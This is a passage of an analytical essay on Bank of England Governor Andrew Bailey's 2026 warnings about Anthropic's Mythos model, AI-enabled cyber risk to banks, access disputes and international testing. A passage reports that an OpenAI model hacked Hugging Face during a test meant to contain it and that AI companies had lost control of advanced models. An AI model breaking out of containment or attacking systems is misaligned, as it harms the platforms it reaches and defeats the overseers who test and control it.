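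The most important missing information was how often Mythos reported flaws in sound code. The contractors who checked Anthropic's reports saw only those that had already been filtered, so their agreement on how serious a flaw was does not show how common false alarms were. If they were constant, Mythos would be much less useful to defenders and attackers alike. The BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline also noted that some experts questioned the alarm about Mythos because the wider industry had not tested the model. Rob Thomas of IBM criticised the restricted release itself, arguing that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment".

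A regulator can answer that it has to act before it has proof. If Anthropic was exaggerating, looking into its claims took some meetings and engineers' time. If it was right, banks that waited for outside confirmation would have wasted part of their head start. Bailey's position was easier to defend than most because he treated Anthropic's claim as something to check, and AISI had already done some checking.

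But this answer would justify the same response to any AI company that announced a frightening product. Companies can benefit from sounding dangerous, and Reuters later observed that the reaction to Mythos had raised both Anthropic's stature and the perceived threat. A regulator who acts before there is proof still needs a way to decide which unproved claims deserve an emergency meeting, and Bailey didn't offer one in his reported remarks.

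### The view from security teams

Five weeks after its "dire consequences" story, Reuters published *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). In it, Isaac Evans, founder of the software security firm Semgrep, complained of "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". Evans accepted that Mythos was a real technical advance, but objected that nobody knew how its abilities would carry over to real attacks and that the official response had gone beyond the evidence.

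An experienced vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos, whom Reuters did not name, said AI had been finding more bugs than security teams could handle "for months if not years", according to the version of the story carried by TechCentral. The researcher said the hard part was confirming the flaws, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Anthony Grieco, chief security officer at the network company Cisco, said Mythos needed a lot of computing power and a well-built software environment around it. Grieco compared a poorly equipped user to someone who has only ever ridden a bike and is handed a Formula 1 car.

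Evans's point about evidence is the easier one for a regulator to answer. A supervisor who waits for evidence about real attacks has to wait until people have been attacked. Some evidence had already appeared, as Google had announced its discovery about AI-equipped attackers nine days earlier. Even the unnamed researcher thought Mythos lowered the barrier to entry, because it found more flaws than earlier models and needed less detailed instructions.

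The researcher's complaint is harder to deal with. If AI had for months been finding more bugs than anyone could fix, regulators who believed in acting before they had proof should have acted sooner. Another warning about how fast AI finds flaws also doesn't much help a bank that is short of people who can safely change thirty-year-old code. Bailey had at least been worried about cyber risk for years, but at Columbia he asked how good Mythos was at finding flaws, when the researcher would probably have asked him about the banks' ability to fix them. Epoch AI's review in June gave the researcher's side some support on discovery, but much less on exploitation.

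### Would Mythos make much difference to attackers?

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, made the most thorough sceptical case in an essay the center published in June or later. Lewis attributed some of the concern to a public relations campaign "intended to support regulatory capture", meaning companies' attempts to shape the rules in their own favour, but mainly argued that attackers were already doing very well without Mythos.

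Lewis divided potential attackers into three groups. Russia, China, the United States, Britain, Israel and a few others had probably had abilities similar to Mythos's for years, at greater expense. The best criminal gangs, mostly Russian-speaking, already had the skill they needed, but would save money and could attack more often. Weaker states and less capable criminals would benefit most. Lewis expected a resulting surge in cybercrime that would be damaging and expensive but would not threaten anyone's existence.

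States also hold back for political reasons. A government that could black out a rival's cities usually doesn't, because it fears starting a larger conflict. Lewis argued that a better hacking tool would not remove that fear.

The argument that attackers have little room to improve is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but Lewis made an exception for the financial sector, which Bailey supervises. Lewis called financial firms the "most troubling" of the new targets. Banks had protected their networks better than most, so the argument is weakest for them. If, to use invented numbers, gangs succeed against 80 of every 100 hospitals they attack but only 5 of every 100 banks, a better tool could add at most 20 hospitals but up to 95 banks.

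Political restraint also gives a bank supervisor limited reassurance. It does not bind criminals and probably does little to discourage a state that steals for revenue. Lewis expected restraint only in the absence of armed conflict, and in April 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. Lewis also expected states to use tools like Mythos to plant hidden code for later use, so they could be preparing attacks even in a year when few are visible.

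Lewis argued that defenders can't patch their way out of the problem, so governments should deter attackers by breaking up their networks and punishing them, which a central bank can't do. Replying that regulators must act before they have proof doesn't do much to answer this, because Lewis wasn't asking for more proof. Bailey's call for rapid evaluation may have been the right use of his powers, but it may also have drawn ministers' attention to defence, the less useful half of the response.

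Wagman (2026), a specialist in AI policy and finance at Harvard, thought officials were focused on the wrong risk altogether. Wagman's concern in *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks* was AI fraud against financial institutions. The impersonation fraud at Fideuram fits that concern better than it fits Bailey's.

### Central banking specialists

Specialists in central banking discussed Mythos a good deal, though seldom in reply to Bailey. *Busting Mythos*, in the trade magazine Central Banking, drew on conversations with about a dozen European authorities and reported that experts stressed the basics of security. A BIS bulletin raised the question of whether this was a "Mythos moment" that called for a fundamental rethink of how robust the systems behind payments and securities trading are. In *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, a commentary for Bocconi University,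 Angeloni (2026) urged European supervisors to treat AI both as a risk to the whole system and as a way to strengthen banks' defences.

The OMFIF reply to Bailey's speech, by Biagio Bossone, an adviser to central banks, does not mention AI or cyber risk. Bossone liked Bailey's idea of uniting interest-rate policy and financial stability under the value of money, but thought he should have asked what central bank money is. Accountants list it as a debt of the central bank, but someone who takes a £10 note to the Bank of England for payment can only get another £10 in the Bank's own money. Bossone concluded that this money is closer to equity, the capital on which all other money rests.

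On the debt view, a central bank's real job is to manage what it has issued and control inflation, and its financial stability work looks like occasional rescues. Bossone sees keeping bank deposits convertible into cash at face value as part of looking after the same capital, which would give central banks a firmer claim to independence in that work.

The argument is elegant but doesn't address the practical problems that worried Bailey. Financial stability would still have no measurable target, and a bank that dislikes a capital rule will lobby against it just as hard regardless of how economists classify banknotes.

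Bossone's version handles one case better than Bailey's scheme, which dealt awkwardly with an attack that stops payments for a week but leaves every pound at its face value. Bossone counted the smooth running of the payments system as part of what protects money's nominal value, so preventing such an attack would be part of a central bank's main purpose.

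## Did Bailey keep to the warning after April?

Bailey returned to the subject on at least nine public occasions between May and November 2026 and did not withdraw the warning on any of them. At first he asked what one company's model could do, but by the autumn he was telling governments to test every model of that kind before release. The change probably came partly because British banks couldn't get hold of Mythos in the spring.

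### Waiting for Mythos

In April, Eastern Eye reported that British banks would have the model within days. On 29 May, Bailey told Bloomberg TV at a central banking conference in Reykjavik that they were still waiting. He said Anthropic was willing to share Mythos on a trial basis, but he thought access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to Milliken's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

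Bailey said he couldn't explain why the process was "a bit different from one company to another". This implies that British banks were having less trouble with at least one other American developer. As background, Milliken said that Anthropic had been arguing with the administration over limits on military use of its models, and that President Trump had just postponed an executive order on how developers deal with the government before releasing advanced models. Bailey is not on record as blaming either.

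The delay makes CMORG's statement of 22 April look even weaker. Its co-chairs, one of them the Bank of England, had called the industry "prepared", but five weeks later the Governor said British banks hadn't yet been able to check their systems with the model.

The delay mattered most for British banks' own code, which outsiders can't examine. If an American bank uses Mythos to find a flaw in a payments program that it shares with a British bank, the software firm can patch the program for both. But the American bank can't search for flaws in a mortgage system that the British bank wrote for itself in the 1990s.

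Bailey also argued in Reykjavik that no country could solve the problem alone. He said it was wrong to think "I've dealt with my banks, that's okay", because banks are "all so heavily interconnected". He didn't apply this argument to the access dispute, but it is relevant there too. American banks exchange payments with British ones every day, so a US government that keeps a defensive tool from British banks leaves its own banks more exposed.

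### Anthropic's briefing for the FSB

Eleven days before the Reykjavik interview, the Financial Times had reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that Anthropic would brief the FSB on Mythos at Bailey's request. Palyekar and Parashuraman, relaying the story for Reuters, wrote that the audience would be leading finance ministries and central banks. An FSB spokesperson said that the body "welcomes engagement with Anthropic and other firms", but this did not confirm the date of the briefing or Bailey's part in it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* also described an invitation from Bailey, but drew on the same Financial Times report.

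The briefing was to cover weaknesses that Mythos had found in the global financial system. That would go beyond what Anthropic published in April, when none of its examples involved a financial institution, though the phrase may only have meant flaws in ordinary software that banks use. Anthropic is unlikely to have listed unpatched flaws in front of officials from two dozen jurisdictions, for the same reason that FSB members are reluctant to discuss their own banks' weaknesses there. A general account of the model's abilities seems more likely. The press release that the Financial Stability Board (2026) issued with Bailey's August letter does not mention a briefing, and it is unclear what members learned from Anthropic.

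Even a frank briefing would have left regulators relying on a company's description of its own product. Bailey came to that problem in July.

### "It is for real"

The Bank of England's half-yearly Financial Stability Report, published on 7 July, found "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational vulnerabilities", according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). At the press conference, Bailey called frontier AI the biggest change since the previous report in December. According to the Bank of England transcript, he described the new models as "a big step forward in terms of capabilities" and added, "We've all heard about it, but it is for real."

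In April Bailey had said that Anthropic "may have found" something. AISI's second round of tests and Epoch AI's review had come out since then, though he did not say what had convinced him. He also spoke of "these models", in the plural. Two days later he wrote to the chair of the Treasury Committee that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind.

A Daily Mail reporter suggested that AI posed a "double whammy", through overpriced shares and the operational risks of frontier models. Bailey called it a "triple whammy", adding financial firms' own use of AI. He said a firm that sets up AI agents to trade had better know how they work, how it controls them and who is legally liable. He had used almost the same phrase as "triple whammy" three months earlier, in his letter of 13 April, but there AI featured only as an expensive sector.

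Phoebe Seers of Reuters asked whether British banks now had Mythos. Access had become more complicated since May. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). At one point the US government had allowed only US nationals access, according to Mint's *AI cyber risk is biggest immediate threat to global financial system*.

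Bailey replied that access "does tend to differ week by week". He welcomed "a resumption of the availability of mythos" and said the Bank was talking to Anthropic about how it would work, but he did not answer yes. Three months after Anthropic announced a head start for defenders, British regulators were still discussing the arrangements.

Another reporter asked whether the White House's interventions were hindering regulators. "No, I'm not pointing the finger at the White House," Bailey said. He had been more willing to mention the administration in May. But he was now asking for "more robust international agreements", which would achieve little without the United States.

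### Who should check the claims?

Bailey's main proposal in July was that other countries should copy the AI Security Institute. A confusing public argument over whether a "jailbreak" had taken place with Mythos led him to this. The word usually means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Bailey admitted he was still trying to understand it, and described the argument as a matter of "oh yes it did, Oh no it didn't". He wanted technical experts with the authority to settle such questions.

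This partly filled a gap in his position in April, when he had offered no way to decide which unproved claims to take seriously. A public laboratory can check such claims without taking the company's word, but it needs access to the model. If one government can cut off foreign access for several weeks, an institute in another country may be unable to test the model, however good its staff. By the end of September, City AM was running the headline "White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog".

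The European Central Bank had taken a firmer line that same day, giving eurozone banks four months to draw up plans against AI-assisted attacks. Bailey thought this was a sensible way to highlight the problem, but he didn't want to issue "edicts". He preferred "getting in a room" with the banks and sharing what each side knew about the flaws. The Bank of England also had flaws to look for, because it runs its own payment system.

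His approach makes sense when neither the supervisor nor the bank knows the answer yet. A bank will also be more open about a weakness if it isn't expecting a penalty. The drawback is that nobody outside the discussions can tell whether the approach is working. An ECB supervisor will know in November which banks have produced a plan, whereas a slow British bank could talk to its supervisor for a year and still take three months to install a patch. The Bank does have other ways of finding out, including tests in which specialists try to break into a bank's systems.

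### The letter to the Daily Mail

In July, Bailey publicly quarrelled with Connor Axiotes, a policy analyst who had written in the Daily Mail about a recent incident at OpenAI. One of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that should have kept it contained. According to Investment International, Axiotes argued that the Bank of England and the National Health Service had weaker defences than Hugging Face, and that a rogue model could easily get into any high street bank.

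In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) agreed that frontier AI was a serious matter but called the claim about the Bank "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He said the Bank had the right investment, expertise and capabilities, and that he could not go into detail for security reasons.

That is a reasonable excuse, but it left readers with nothing to check. It also put him in the position CMORG had been in three months earlier. A central banker wants banks to worry enough to spend money on patching and depositors not to worry at all, but both read the same newspapers. His two messages are consistent, since a well-defended institution can still have flaws that nobody has found, but they are hard to deliver in one letter.

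The letter widened the warning Bailey gave in April, when he talked about flaws in software. He wrote that frontier AI may make attacks faster and easier, outages more disruptive, and "scams by criminals more convincing". Wagman had complained in April that officials were neglecting AI fraud. By July, fraudsters had circulated AI-generated fakes of Bailey and the politician Nigel Farage, and Bailey had been told that a cryptocurrency scam was behind them. At the July press conference he dismissed the content as nonsense but said the quality was good enough for "all sorts of bad purposes".

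He also wrote that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models "before wider deployment". He repeated versions of that request for the rest of the year.

### "The most immediate concern"

Bailey's next letter to the G20, dated 28 August and published on 31 August, went to finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* noted that the letter focused on AI, unlike his previous two. According to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, he wrote that "the most immediate concern" for the financial system was how frontier AI might affect cyber risk.

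News outlets took this as a ranking of every danger to finance. Mint called cyber risk the "biggest immediate threat to global financial system" in a headline. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* described it as the most immediate concern facing the system. Bailey more likely meant that cyber risk would come first among the problems frontier AI could cause for finance. The Financial Stability Board press release puts the phrase right after a sentence about the emergence of frontier models, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a law firm's summary, places it in the same context. Much of the rest of the letter was about government debt, private credit and investors borrowing to buy shares, and he did not say these mattered less.

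"Immediate" also refers to time. City AM had similarly turned the Columbia remark, which was about the latest problem, into one about the largest.

### Speed, scale and economics

Bailey wrote that frontier AI may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Any one of these three changes could cause trouble without the others.

Speed matters most during the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation. Suppose a criminal needs three weeks to turn a new patch into an exploit. A bank that installs patches within two weeks is safe from that exploit. If a model can do the criminal's work overnight, the same bank is exposed for up to thirteen days.

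Scale is the number of targets an attacker can handle at once. A gang with three skilled members might study three banks at a time. With a hundred copies of a capable model, it could study forty banks and their suppliers in the same week. When firms plan their response to a cyberattack, they often assume that most other firms will still be working and able to help. Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", which could leave them without that help.

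Economics is the least obvious of the three. Suppose an attack on a small building society costs £50,000 in skilled labour and has a one in ten chance of bringing in £200,000. The attacker would take £20,000 on average, which is less than the attack costs. If a model cuts the cost to £5,000, the same attack makes an average profit of £15,000. The building society hasn't changed, but being small no longer protects it.

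*A Mythos moment?* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, concluded that frontier models strengthen defence as well as attack, but that the costs are asymmetric and may favour attackers. One reason is that a bank has to test and install many fixes, while an attacker needs only one flaw that still works. The bulletin also said the medium-term effect depends on who can use the best models, who has the computing power to run them, and what people stand to gain. Bailey's "may" was therefore about right for the evidence in August. The Record reported that Microsoft and others were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet seen widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

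Bailey thought the harm could spread through a "system-wide" loss of confidence, especially because so many firms rely on "highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). If a large provider fails, people may withdraw money even from banks that don't use it.

### What Bailey asked for

His request on model release was the most ambitious part of the letter and the vaguest. He wrote that supporting "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" should be a priority. He also noted that many jurisdictions lacked "the protocols in place to manage the development, release and deployment" of these models, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. He said governments should take "appropriate steps", which could mean anything from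 a voluntary code to a licence.

Bailey introduced the request with "in my view", which suggests that the Financial Stability Board's members had not agreed on it. The FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". It has no authority over AI developers, but Bailey was writing to finance ministers, whose governments could legislate.

He was much more specific about recovery. Firms should be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on blank machines. Normally a bank whose main computers fail switches to a second set. That doesn't help if an intruder has been in both sets for a month, or has wiped them. The UK government's National Risk Register describes an attack that overwrites the data on a financial institution's drives. The Record reported that in this scenario restoring the systems could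 take years, and that doubts about account balances could set off widespread withdrawals.

This is probably the soundest of his requests, because it doesn't depend on who is right about Mythos. A bank that can rebuild itself in four days is better off whether the attacker used a frontier model, an old exploit or a stolen password. But it is expensive, because the bank needs spare equipment, a copy of its records that no intruder can reach, and staff who have rehearsed the rebuild. If the rebuilt system still has the flaw that let the attacker in, the attacker can come back, so the bank also has to find and patch that flaw before it reconnects.

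But a bank can't rebuild its cloud provider, so Bailey also asked for resilience among "critical third-party technology providers and other common service providers", in a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons. A single bank has little influence over a company the size of Microsoft. Using two providers gives some protection, but it costs more and adds more software that may have flaws. Supervisors from several countries would have a better chance of getting such a company to change if they all asked for the same thing. Bailey worried that they wouldn't, writing that differences between countries in law, cyber skills and capacity to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability".

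The technology companies were already saying something similar. On 27 August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter saying that "status quo security won't be enough". They recommended that businesses defend themselves with frontier AI tools, which several of the signatories sell. The FSB was looking into how financial firms could use such tools safely.

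### "One of those OMG moments"

On 14 September Bailey told guests at a City of London Police Authority Board dinner that learning of the advances in frontier AI had been "one of those OMG moments", and that nothing he had come across in the months since had changed his mind.

Bailey was describing his first reaction, although City AM reported the remark as a comment on the latest advances. He seems to have been retelling the morning he had joked about at Columbia, when "you wake up to find" the news about Anthropic. This time he didn't joke about a past life or express doubt about whether Anthropic had really found anything.

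Of all his remarks, this is the most direct evidence of whether he stood by the warning, but it is weaker as evidence about AI. By September he could have read that Mythos was perhaps no great advance at finding flaws, and that many security specialists thought officials had overreacted. He gave no sign of having weighed those points, and a dinner speech wasn't the place for it. He was arguing that Britain needed to "double down on expertise and specialism", and his audience was responsible for a police force that specialises in fraud.

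### Self-improving models

Bailey's argument changed more on 30 September. Lyon (2026) reported on the first of a planned series of letters by the Governor about AI in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*. Bailey was concerned that the most powerful systems form a "closed loop", in which AI increasingly helps to improve AI. He thought this reduced "the ability of society to exercise meaningful oversight and intervention", and wanted an agreed way for authorities to test such models and step in.

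In April, Bailey had worried that criminals would use a model to find flaws and break into banks, and patching the flaws is a sensible response to that. Now he also worried about what a model might do without being told to. No criminal was using the OpenAI model when it hacked Hugging Face, and Lyon wrote that several of the largest AI companies had by then reported losing control of advanced models.

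Self-improvement also makes testing harder, because a test covers only the version of the model that the laboratory had on the day. AISI's first results for Mythos already seem to have been behind the version in use, even though people were building that model in the ordinary way. If a system changes every few weeks, a certificate from March may mean little by June. This is a strong argument for testing after release as well as before, which Bailey soon began to ask for.

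Bailey was moving away from the subjects on which a central banker's opinion carries special weight. He knows a great deal about what happens when payments stop, but in July he had said of deepfakes, "I don't count myself as a technical expert", and controlling self-improving AI is a harder technical question. His description of the danger depends on what others have told him. His case for testing is still sound, because not knowing how a system behaves is a reason to test it.

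### An optimist in Zurich

Bailey gave a lecture at the University of Zurich on 9 November, advertised as "Central Bank Independence in Today's World". His published speech on the same subject at Columbia in April did not mention AI, but the published text of the Zurich lecture did. He said that advanced AI had increased the threat of cyberattacks, and called for more extensive testing before and after release and for better reporting, monitoring and investigation of incidents. Testing might also show that people needed more ways to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

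He also said that he remained optimistic about AI because it could help economies produce more and keep growing faster. In a speech in Sheffield on 21 May, which the BIS also published, he had called AI the likely next "general-purpose technology", a term economists use for inventions such as electricity that change most industries. At the July press conference he had described himself as "very positive on AI".

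In Zurich he connected the optimism with the warning. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies, assuming that other businesses and the public will want what they sell. Bailey argued that if a few serious incidents make people distrust AI, those investments could lose value and not recover until somebody deals with the cause. An AI-assisted attack on a large bank might then both stop payments and frighten investors out of AI shares. In July he had listed those as separate risks.

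The argument also bears on when to write the rules, a question he had raised in Washington. He had feared that early rules might distort the technology. If public trust is a condition of commercial success, some early rules could help developers, and he said as much: "AI will succeed as a tool of humans." He may be too hopeful. A company gains from the public's trust in AI generally, but it bears the whole loss from delaying its own release for a test, so each company has a reason to let the others be careful. This is a reason to make testing compulsory, but Bailey is not on record as going that far.

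### How much had governments adopted by December?

Bailey was still calling for action on 26 November, when the Bank of England published its next Financial Stability Report. The Bank now described cyber and operational risks as "a more prominent threat to financial stability", and said recent incidents showed how hard AI agents are to control, individually and in groups. At the press conference, Milliken and Seers reported, Bailey called for more international cooperation on testing models before and after release, especially involving China. He said other countries needed to join in whatever their view of multilateralism, and added that the journalists probably knew whom he meant. Reuters' *Bailey, gouverneur de la Banque d'Angleterre, appelle à une initiative internationale* gives these last remarks in machine translation, so his exact words may have differed. He named nobody, but this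 sounds like a criticism of Washington, although he had declined to assign blame in July.

By early December, there was no binding international agreement on testing models before release. The closest US equivalent was the framework that Trump had postponed in May. Lawfare reported that an executive order in June called for developers to give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary and does not give British or Indian supervisors any results.

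More had happened on access. Mythos was available again from July, and in October Anthropic announced its broader scheme for vetted security professionals. These steps addressed much of Bailey's 29 May complaint, but he had wanted access that didn't depend on decisions in Washington, and nothing guarantees that.

Bailey's requests to banks needed no new agreement, because British regulators already had the powers. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*, issued in May, states that it is "not intended to introduce new expectations". The three institutions were telling firms to do faster what the rules on operational resilience already required. The Bank of England plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 test, which will let it see which firms have done so.

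Bailey's proposals for AI developers have made the least progress, and he has the least power over them. The next G20 meeting is in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
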